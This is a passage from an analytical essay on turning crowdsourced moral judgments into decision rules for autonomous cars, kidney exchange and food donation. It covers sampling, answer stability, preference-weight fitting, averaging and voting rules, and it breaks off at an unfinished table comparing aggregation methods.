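A better approach is to recruit a sample that resembles the population. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, whom they tried to match to each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity. They found only 328 of the 467 Americans over 58 they needed, and they had to exclude 647 participants who failed attention checks. The shortage of older respondents is a problem in a survey about whether to sacrifice the old for the young, but the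 sample was still much closer to the public than the Moral Machine's. This approach limited Bigman and Gray to a few simple questions in two countries. Awad and colleagues thought that testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible.

Even a perfect cross-section of the public may not be the right group to ask. Awad and colleagues defend their sample as probably close to the tech-savvy people who will buy the first driverless cars. That is useful to a manufacturer who wants to know what customers will accept, but the cars will also affect pedestrians who never buy one. In earlier research by three of the Moral Machine's creators, described in Scientific American, nearly 2,000 people said that a car ought to value passengers and pedestrians equally, but that they would prefer to buy one that put its passengers first. Because people give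 different answers as citizens and as customers, researchers have to decide in which role to ask them.

The question of who is affected is sharper in kidney allocation. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) recommends more representative samples and suggests that the views of doctors, policymakers and people in the exchange might deserve priority. These people know much more than the average online worker about what is at stake. But a patient on the waiting list also has a great deal to gain from the answer, which would disqualify him as a judge on Rawls's account, though not as a party to a compromise. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a middle course, in which researchers asked ordinary people to imagine they were on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. This encourages them to think beyond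 the two patients in front of them, but it doesn't give them the knowledge a real committee would have.

### What people could say

Someone who thinks a car should ignore whether its victims are men or women cannot say so on the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray tested how much this matters by randomly dividing their American and British participants into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether to program cars to kill elderly people to save children or to do the reverse. The other group could also choose to have the cars treat both equally.

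People who had to choose one group over the other answered much like the Moral Machine's visitors, with 87.7% wanting cars to save women over men and 96.1% wanting them to save children over the elderly. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women and 77.3% for children and the elderly. With that option, support for saving more lives over fewer fell from 99.6% to 60%.

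The wording explains part of this change. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noticed that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third could be described just as accurately as saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. On half of the questions, this wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points. The table compares the results with the Moral Machine's.

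| Factor | Moral Machine effect | Chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.51 | 17.9% |
| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% |
| Crossing legally | 0.35 | at most 46.9% |
| Social status | 0.35 | 84.7% |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 88.8% |
| Gender | 0.12 | 92.6% |

Legality and social status have the same effect in the Moral Machine's data, so a designer relying on them would treat the two factors as equally important. But 84.7% of the people who could choose equality wanted the car to ignore status, while 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obey the law. A forced choice shows which way people lean if they have to use a factor, but not whether they want the car to use it at all.

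After judging 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained. For gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians over passengers, the most common setting was equality. The sliders clearly contradicted the choices only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment when they could. Awad and colleagues accept that the original choices may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

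The two methods therefore agree about status but disagree about age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may have been reluctant to move it because they didn't like to contradict themselves. If so, the sliders underestimate support for equality. Awad and colleagues reply that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in the dilemmas, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is true, but age is hard to ignore when it is the most obvious difference between two pictures.

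It is also unclear what people mean by equal treatment. Paulo and colleagues point out that it could mean ignoring personal traits or choosing at random. A car that tossed a coin would kill the larger group about half the time, but only 0.3% of Bigman and Gray's participants said they wanted to save fewer people rather than more. Some of those who chose equality may have wanted the car not to make this kind of decision, or wanted experts to make it. A better survey would describe exactly what the car would do under each option.

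### What the pictures suggest

Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the site encourages people's biases as well as recording them. When a drawing shows little besides a large woman on one side and a fit man on the other, visitors will choose by whatever difference they can see. The picture also suggests that fitness is an acceptable reason for letting someone die. Jaques adds that the site's labels are poor measures of anyone's value to society, since many homeless people are war veterans and some doctors are criminals. A car also could not reliably recognise these traits from someone's appearance.

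Any bias that the pictures encourage is shared across respondents, so adding more respondents can't remove it. But the pictures can't explain all of the preferences, because the site displayed fitness and gender as prominently as age and they had much smaller effects. Visitors evidently had some of these preferences before they came to the site.

The drawings can also be ambiguous. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, report that relatives who tried the site disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, and reached different verdicts as a result. Awad and colleagues had compared visitors who opened the written descriptions with those who didn't, and found that the effects went in the same direction in both groups but were larger among those who opened the descriptions. Confusion about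 the pictures therefore seems to have weakened the results rather than created them. The site's creators also varied the order of the dilemmas and found that it made little difference, although Furey and Hill complain that the site did not control for order.

Furey and Hill's complaint about the range of cases is more serious. Suppose a car must hit one of two vehicles, and only one vehicle's passenger is wearing a seatbelt. Hitting that vehicle would probably save more lives, but it would punish the passenger for taking care. They think that most people would object, and that the Moral Machine makes saving the most lives look more popular than it is by leaving out such examples. They go too far when they say that the site brings out only the intuition that numbers matter, since its respondents also had a fairly strong preference for sparing people who obey the signal. Still, respondents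 can't show that seatbelts matter to them if no dilemma includes one.

### One swerve or a policy for every journey

Jaques would still object if the offensive traits were removed, mainly because the site asks about a single car on a single occasion. "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," Jaques writes, and a policy affects every journey and the behaviour of everyone who knows about it. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars always spared the young over the old, children could safely run around a supermarket car park, while elderly people would be in constant danger of being run over. In Jaques's view, a rule that favours people who cross legally amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking. Thinking about policy also brings up options that the site's two buttons leave out, such as guardrails, better-placed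 crossings and clearer sightlines.

The car park example is exaggerated. Cars in a car park move so slowly that a rule for unavoidable deaths would hardly ever apply, so elderly shoppers would have little to fear. The argument is much stronger for ordinary driving, and the best illustration comes from the Moral Machine's own creators. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes a driverless car travelling between a truck and a cyclist. By moving slightly towards one of them, the car shifts a little risk among the truck, the cyclist and its own passengers. No single movement looks like a decision about who should die, but over millions of miles the movements together affect who does.

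Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Twenty people die under either program, so counting deaths doesn't settle which is better. Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem. They concede that people's answers about a single crash where the deaths are certain don't solve it, but think these answers are a useful starting point for studying it.

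People may also have good reason to judge one decision differently from many, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher and decision theorist, gives the example of an automated rescue centre with one team and two accidents. Sending the team to the first accident is certain to save one person. Sending it to the second has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in preferring to be sure of saving one.

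Suppose a regulator has to choose one rule for 100 such cases with independent outcomes. Always taking the certain option saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100, which would require fewer than 34 of the gambles to succeed, is less than 0.5%. Insisting on certainty therefore looks unreasonably cautious. If many respondents chose the certain option when a survey asked about one rescue, a machine that followed them every time would almost certainly let more people die than necessary.

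Thoma does not think it is obvious whether a designer should ask about one decision or about the whole fleet. Asking about one decision seems right if a car acts on behalf of its user, but a regulator is responsible for the whole fleet. The Moral Machine's answers can't help here, since all of its outcomes are certain.

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* gives a reasonable defence of this simplicity by comparing the site's dilemmas to controlled experiments, in which researchers keep everything constant except the factors they want to study. If a realistic crash involved a wet road, a truck close behind and five possible manoeuvres, it would be hard to tell which detail had decided people's answers, and the answers might apply only to that crash. For the same reason, the site's creators deliberately left out the option of driving more slowly and stopping safely, which would have let visitors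 avoid the hard choice.

Isolating a factor helps show whether it matters to people, but is less useful for deciding how much it should count on the road, because its importance may change when the other details return. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save two for certain might refuse if the car had detected the two people with only 60% confidence. Awad and colleagues mention a comparison of virtual reality with written surveys, by Sütfeld and colleagues, which suggests that the Moral Machine's results carry over to other ways of presenting a dilemma. But a crash in virtual reality can leave out as much detail as one in a drawing, and Awad and colleagues call for more research.

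Asking about policy does not automatically change people's answers either. Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed, and participants who had only two options still answered like the Moral Machine's visitors. In their third study, they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it could save, while the other's also depended on personal traits such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. However, the question grouped the traits together, so anyone who wanted cars to favor children but not the rich had to accept both preferences or neither.

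### Asking the same person again

A person may answer the same question differently a few days later. We can't measure how often this happens with the Moral Machine, because it has so many dilemmas that hardly anyone will have seen the same one twice. The best evidence comes from research on kidney allocation.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the questions in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. Three of the six had an obvious answer and three were meant to be controversial. The researchers ran the experiment twice, and analysed the answers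 of 19 people the first time and 52 the second.

People hardly ever changed their answers to the obvious questions. On the controversial ones, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time. This is more than it sounds, because the rate cannot exceed 50%, the result for someone who picks each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment answered all six questions consistently. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were least consistent when the two patients were almost equally deserving by their own standards.

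The sample was small, but a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Depending on the question, they changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the patients' features favoured different choices. The true rates could be higher, because 1,410 people started the study and those who kept coming back may have been unusually conscientious. The results are in line with earlier research on trolley-style dilemmas, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others, as Boerstler and colleagues report.

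### What unstable answers do to a fitted model

A program that fits weights to someone's answers learns most from hard questions. If one patient is better in every respect, almost any sensible set of weights predicts the same choice, so the answer reveals little. To learn how many years of life a respondent would trade off against a patient's having children, the program needs questions where the two considerations nearly balance. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people are least consistent on these questions.

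To measure how much a person's model changed between sessions, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's views precisely. Even for simulated people who followed fixed rules perfectly, the two models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. But models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than two models of the same person.

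In a large crowd, these changes don't alter the direction of a preference, but they make it look weaker. If respondents' settled view is to spare the young 90% of the time, the effect is 0.80. But if each answer has a 15% chance of being reversed, they will spare the young only 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), and the effect falls to 0.56. Adding more respondents doesn't help, because random reversals always push the result towards an even split. If people waver more over some features than others, the program will underestimate those features the most, so the relative weights will be wrong too.

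When opinion is closely divided, people's wavering can also make the winner uncertain. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' questions, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient, and people departed from their own usual choice nearly 14% of the time. With 52 people, the same group might well have favoured the other patient on a different day. A much larger crowd would make the winner more certain, though not the strength of the preference.

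Some inconsistency may be harmless from the respondent's point of view. A person who thinks two patients have equally good claims can pick either one without changing any principle. But the choice matters to the patients, so a designer might prefer to record a tie and break it openly rather than let a random click decide who gets the kidney.

Other changes are real shifts in how people decide. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's answers and tested it on answers left out of the training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose choices and fitted models both varied a lot than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse as more questions went by, in three of four comparisons. These changes appeared within about two weeks, and a car might run the same software for years.

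When someone's answers change, it is not obvious which ones the machine should follow. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide. Or practice may have helped them work out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so researchers would have to ask people why their answers changed.

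## Turning individual choices into one decision rule

Once researchers have settled which answers to use, they still have to turn millions of them into a rule that a car can apply in a fraction of a second, even to crashes nobody has judged. The voting-based system of Noothigattu and colleagues produces such a rule in four steps: collection, learning, summarization and aggregation. Two smaller systems, one for donated kidneys and one for donated food, combine people's answers in other ways.

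### Collection: describing each outcome in numbers

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people made on the Moral Machine, about 14 per person. They described each outcome with 23 features. Twenty count the characters of each type, and one gives the total. The other two record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

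Mathematicians write a list of features like this as a single letter, x. The website always showed two outcomes, but a real car might have five possible manoeuvres, so the system has to rank any number of options, including ones no respondent saw.

### Learning: from one person's answers to weights

The system gives each respondent a list of weights, β, with one weight for each feature. To score an option, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. This score is written β·x, where x is the option's list of features. If a respondent's weights are 0.7 for each person spared and an extra 0.5 for each child, sparing two children scores 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.4.

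People don't always choose the option with the higher score, so the system needs a model of their inconsistency. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which comes from research on how people compare things. In this model, the value a respondent sees in an option x varies randomly, following a bell curve with mean β·x. The respondent picks whichever option looks better at that moment, so the probability of choosing x over another option z is Φ(β·(x−z)).

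Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, Φ(0) is 0.5, so the respondent is equally likely to choose either option. If one option leads by 0.5, the respondent chooses it with probability 0.69. A lead of 1 raises the probability to 0.84, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.98. The model therefore predicts that people choose less consistently when a decision is close than when it is easy, which is what Boerstler and colleagues found with kidney patients.

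A respondent's weights can't be observed directly, so the program searches for the weights that make that person's answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose a respondent spared two children rather than three adults, and then three adults rather than one child. With weights of 1.0 per person and 0.2 extra per child, the first answer has a probability of 27% and the second 96%, so the probability of both is about 26%. With weights of 0.7 and 0.5, the probabilities are 62% and 82%, or about 50% for both. The program would select the second set of weights and keep adjusting them as long as the fit improved.

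In practice, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. If x₁ is the option that the respondent chose in the first question and z₁ the one rejected, and so on for n questions, it maximises

log Φ(β·(x₁−z₁)) + … + log Φ(β·(xₙ−zₙ)).

This sum has no false peaks where the search could get stuck, so fitting weights for more than a million people is practical.

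However, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* that the sum may have no highest point. Weights of 1 and 1 would favour both of the answers above and give them a combined probability of 71%. Doubling the weights to 2 and 2 raises this to more than 95%, and doubling them again raises it to more than 99.9%. Larger weights always fit better. This happens whenever some set of weights reproduces all of a person's answers. It should be common in the Moral Machine's data, because the program has 23 weights to adjust and only about 14 answers to reproduce, so it can often reproduce them all.

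Wang and colleagues solve this by limiting the total size of each person's weights, which their technique for protecting respondents' privacy also requires. But the designer has to choose the limit, and for a perfectly consistent respondent it determines how large the weights become. Larger weights then have more influence in the next step.

### Summarization: averaging the weights

Ideally, the car would use each respondent's model to predict how that person would rank the available options, then combine the predictions. But it can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights into a single set beforehand.

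Noothigattu and colleagues average the respondents' weights because this produces the summary model whose values come closest to the average of those assigned by the respondents' models. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an option x, the only part of the divergence that depends on the summary's weights is (β̄·x − β·x)², where β̄ is the average of the individual weights and β is the summary's. This square can't be less than zero, and it is zero for every option when the summary uses the average weights. The researchers would have preferred to match the average of the respondents' predicted rankings, but found no straightforward way to compute the best weights for that.

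An example with three invented respondents shows what averaging does. The car can spare either three adults or two children, and the model has two features, the number of people spared and the number of children among them. The three adults are represented as (3, 0) and the two children as (2, 2).

| Model | Weight per person | Extra weight per child | Score of three adults | Score of two children | Probability of sparing the children |
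|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| Respondent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Respondent C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Summary | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.62 |

In the summary model, the children score 2.4 and the adults 2.1, so the decision is to spare the children. The difference of 0.3 is the average of the three respondents' differences. B favours the children by 1.6, while A favours the adults by 0.6 and C favours them by 0.1. A majority vote would spare the adults, but the average favours the children because B's preference is stronger than A's and C's combined.

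The figure of 0.62 is the probability that an imaginary person with the average weights would spare the children, not the share of respondents who want to spare them. Averaging the probabilities of the three real respondents gives 0.56. The car picks the option with the higher score, so it would spare the children every time, not 62% or 56% of the time.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to count B's strong preference for more. If each person's weights measure how much better or worse the outcomes are for that person, a machine that follows the average weights produces the greatest total welfare. This utilitarian rule lets one person who cares a great deal outvote two who care very little.

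But the fitted weights depend on how predictably people answer as well as how much they care. The model assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of randomness, so the more predictably someone answers, the larger their weights. Suppose B cared about children just as much but answered less predictably, so that the program gave B weights of 0.2 and 0.5, half the original size. The summary would then score the adults at 1.90 and the children at 1.93, almost a tie. If B's weights were 40% of their original size, the car would spare the adults. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer predictably, and a respondent could exploit this by giving exaggerated answers.

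The effect of averaging also depends on how people disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people judging kidney patients and food donations mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against an option, but disagreed on how much. Averaging their weights therefore gives a moderate version of a view they share. On the Moral Machine, people often disagreed about the direction. If half the respondents prefer to spare men and the other half prefer equally strongly to spare women, the average weight for gender is zero. The car would then ignore gender, which might be a good compromise but isn't what any of these respondents chose.

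### Aggregation: why the voting rule stops mattering

When the car meets a dilemma, the summary model gives a probability for each possible ranking of the options. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of the vote, so a ranking with a probability of 10% gets 10% of the votes. A voting rule then picks the winning option.

Different voting rules can choose different winners from the same votes. Plurality elects the option that the most voters rank first. The Borda rule gives points for each position in a ranking. With five options, first place earns four points, second place three, and last place none. Copeland's rule counts how many other options each option would beat in a two-way contest.

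Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice between these rules makes little difference here. Their theorem covers every rule that ignores who cast which vote and is also monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, if some voters move a winning option up in their rankings, it still wins and no losing option becomes a winner. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so if two options swap places in every ranking, they swap places in the result. Under any rule the theorem covers, the option with the highest score, β̂·x, where β̂ is the summary's list of weights, wins or ties for the win. The car can therefore score each option and take the highest instead of running an election.

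The proof compares pairs of rankings that differ only in that the children and the adults have swapped places. Suppose the car could also hit a wall. One such pair is "children, wall, adults" and "adults, wall, children". Because the children have the higher average score, the summary model makes the ranking with the children above the adults at least as probable as the other. This holds for every such pair, so no monotonic and neutral rule can elect the adults without also electing the children.

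Scoring the options one by one has another benefit, which Noothigattu and colleagues call stability. In an ordinary election, removing losing options can change the winner. In their example, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda rule, x wins with an average of 3 points to 2.5 for y. If u and v drop out, y wins with 1.5 points to 1 for x, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A car that worked like this might hit different people depending on whether its options included an extra manoeuvre it would never choose. With the summary model, the Borda and Copeland rules avoid this problem.

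Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to more kinds of model and more voting rules. They prove that in unrestricted elections, several well-known rules can elect one option and leave out another that a majority prefers to it. When the votes come from a suitable model, many rules choose the same best options. Fioravanti and colleagues think this will help designers justify a machine's decisions, since they can appeal to the good properties of all these rules at once.

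That would be a weak justification to offer A and C. The rules agree because the votes come from a single set of average weights, not from three people with different views. The theorem guarantees that the car follows the summary model under any reasonable rule, but not that the summary is fair to the respondents. Averaging sets how much B's preference counts against the other two before the voting rule is applied.

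### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated respondents because they did not know real people's true weights. They invented weights for 20 respondents on 10 features, generated answers from those weights, and fitted new weights to the answers. They then checked how often the true and fitted weights led to the same winner among five options. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per respondent and 92.4% with 100.

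The Moral Machine is a harder case because it has more features and fewer answers per person. When the researchers doubled the number of features to 20, accuracy with 30 comparisons fell to 74.6%. They acknowledge that 14 comparisons may not be enough for truly accurate individual models, but believe that much of the error cancels out when they combine the models. They also report that later work improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help to estimate each person's weights. This disadvantages people with unusual views, because the program will tend to pull their weights towards the average.

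The researchers could test the summarization step on the real data. For 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner across all the individual models. They estimated that winner by repeatedly picking a respondent at random and drawing a ranking from that person's model. The two choices matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Both rates are high, especially the second, since a random guess among ten options would match only 10% of the time.

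These percentages measure how closely the summary reproduces the fitted models, not whether the choices are morally correct or even whether the models predict what respondents would really choose. If every respondent's model were wrong in the same way, the summary could still match the models 98% of the time. The test also uses the models' average probability rather than the majority's preference. In the three-person illustration, that average is 0.56 for the children, so the summary's choice of the children would count as a match even though two of the three respondents lean towards the adults.

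Wojtowicz and colleagues tested individual models against real answers. They fitted linear weights for 200 Moral Machine visitors who had answered unusually many questions, then predicted answers they had kept out of the fitting. The predictions were right 60.1% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models used only the 20 types of character and ignored whether people were crossing legally, so a fuller model would probably do better. The models were also overconfident. They scored 1.005 on log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily and on which lower is better. Giving every option a 50% probability would have scored 0.693.

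Poor models of individuals can still produce a good average if their errors are random. They are a bigger problem for the claim that the car's decisions take each person's views into account, because many of the models capture those views only roughly.

### Kidneys: weights that only break ties

Weights play a much smaller role in the kidney exchange experiment. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first had the public suggest the features, asking 100 people to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the question had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 times against 5, and general health 44 times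 against 9.

The researchers turned these into three contrasts. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each of the 289 online workers judged all 28. With so few types, the researchers could estimate a score for each one without assuming that the effects of age, drinking and cancer simply add up.

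The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission had a score of 0.236. The model predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 1 ÷ (1 + 0.236), or about 81%, of the time. A simpler model, which built each score from separate effects of age, drinking and cancer, ranked some patient types differently. For example, it ranked the 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer above the 30-year-old with cancer who rarely drank, while the first model ranked them the other way round.

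Freedman and colleagues warn that a score four times as high means only that people choose that patient more reliably, not that saving the patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this the main limitation of the kidney system, which adds up the scores as if they measured benefit to society. But Noothigattu and colleagues' own averaging method is open to a similar objection, because it treats predictable answers as strong preferences.

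The kidney system avoids much of this problem by using the scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of matches, then uses the scores to choose between the plans that achieve it. The researchers restricted the scores to this role because they had never asked anyone whether two patients of a favoured type should come before three of another.

In simulations of five years of matching, changing how ties were broken meant that healthy young patients who rarely drank were matched nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with cancer in remission. Under the standard algorithm, every type of patient had about a 62% chance of a match. The change mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had similar chances under both algorithms.

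The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the eight types in the same order. A designer of this system therefore needs to get the order right but can be quite wrong about the sizes of the scores. This isn't true of the averaged weights for the car, where changing only the size of B's weights changed who died.

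### Food: a vote between separate models

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteer drivers and people from the receiving organisations to design an algorithm together. These participants had a stake in the result and much more relevant experience than a visitor to a website. The food pantries' clients did not take part, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them.

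Each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and how long ago the organisation had last received food. Thirteen of them later judged another 50 to 100 pairs. Participants could also write their own scoring rules by deciding how many points each feature should earn. The researchers tested the model based on a participant's judgments and the model based on their rules on 50 new comparisons, then showed the participant both models and asked which one represented them better.

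Noothigattu and colleagues say the learned models predict choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The individual results in *WeBuildAI* are more mixed. The researchers could test models for 14 participants, and the learned models averaged about 83% accuracy. Seven were at least 90% accurate, and the other seven ranged from 56% to 86%. The rules that participants wrote themselves averaged about 78%, but they were much more accurate than the learned models for the two participants whose choices the learned models predicted worst.

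Of the 15 people asked, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One participant from a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, and he didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons. If we accept his view, his rule described his values better than the learned model did, although the model described his habits more accurately. The Moral Machine's visitors never had a chance to inspect and reject their models.

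The food system also differs in combining people's rankings instead of averaging their models. For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule converts these rankings to points and adds them up. Since only the rankings count, a person whose model has large weights gets no extra influence. The participants wanted some roles to count for more, and on average gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, the receiving organisations 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%. The calculation takes about five seconds, which is acceptable for food deliveries but far too slow for a car whose brakes have failed. A human dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

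Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the staff had, giving the less-served half of the organisations about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. It also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the typical trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The participants and the nonprofit could check these results against goals they had stated, such as greater equity without longer drives, but nobody has a comparable list of goals for deciding whom a car should hit.

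### What a linear rule misses

The models learned for individual people, for both cars and food, use linear weights, so a feature counts the same whatever else is true of the option. People don't always judge this way. The importance they give one feature may depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction.

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for interactions in about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted one model to everybody's answers instead of one per person. Their best simple rule added a weight for each character, a penalty for crossing illegally and a penalty for making the car swerve. It predicted 76.3% of new answers correctly. A neural network, a much more flexible program that can learn interactions by itself, predicted 77.4%.

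Although the difference is only about one percentage point, in some dilemmas the simple rule predicted the opposite of what most people chose. The table lists three of these dilemmas, and in each the car has to swerve to spare the first character.

| Dilemma | People who spared the first character | Simple rule's prediction | Neural network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in a stroller crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% |
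| Pregnant woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Girl crossing illegally, or old woman crossing legally | 66.3% | 35.8% | 67.9% |

A car that followed the simple rule would run over the baby to save the cat. The rule subtracts the same penalties for swerving and for breaking the law whether the alternative is to hit a cat or a person, and together these penalties outweigh the difference in value between a baby and a cat. Most people evidently think the signal matters much less when the choice is between a human and an animal.

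To fix this, Agrawal and colleagues used the neural network to find dilemmas where the simple rule failed, then added new features to the rule, such as whether the dilemma set humans against animals or the old against the young. With six such features, the rule's accuracy rose to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's, and people could still read its weights. A linear rule can therefore include interactions, as long as someone notices them and adds them as features. The improved rule still made errors, such as overestimating how much people favour humans over animals when all of the humans are criminals.

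This works well with millions of answers but not with a few dozen. The neural network became more accurate than the simpler models only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. Some participants in the food project preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a linear weight can't represent. Lee and colleagues added squared features to capture this, but the predictions became slightly less accurate because the program had more weights to estimate from the same answers. More complicated combinations made the predictions even less accurate.

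Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern. Adding squared features reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 77.6% for the food data and from 60.1% to 58.6% for the Moral Machine. Adding every interaction between two types of character also failed to help on the Moral Machine. Adding interactions helped only with the kidney patient data, where each respondent had answered about 480 questions, and accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. It couldn't have risen much further, because respondents changed their answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question again.

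Designers of a voting-based car therefore face a trade-off. If they fit one model to everyone's answers, they can discover that people would never sacrifice a baby for a cat because of a traffic signal, but they lose the individual models that the voting method needs. If they fit a model to each person, 14 answers are too few to reveal such exceptions. They could learn the exceptions from the whole crowd and then fit individual weights to the longer list of features, but each added feature makes those weights harder to estimate. No model, however flexible, can learn an interaction with a feature that the questions left out.

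## Choosing how disagreement is settled and what is not put to a vote

A majority vote among A, B and C, the three invented respondents, spares the three adults, while averaging their weights spares the two children. Both methods use the same three models and apply the same rule to everyone, but they lead the car to kill different people. The respondents' answers don't show which method the car should follow, because nobody asked them about that.

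### Counting heads or counting strength of preference

The two methods disagree because B's weights are lopsided, giving the children a lead of 1.6 that outweighs the adults' leads of 0.6 with A and 0.1 with C. The average still favours the children, by about 2.5 to 2.3, after we rescale all three sets of weights to the same overall length, so the larger size of B's weights is not the only reason.

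Other methods are possible, and a designer who knew the weights could choose the victims by choosing the method.

| Method | What it takes from each respondent | Result |
|---|---|---|
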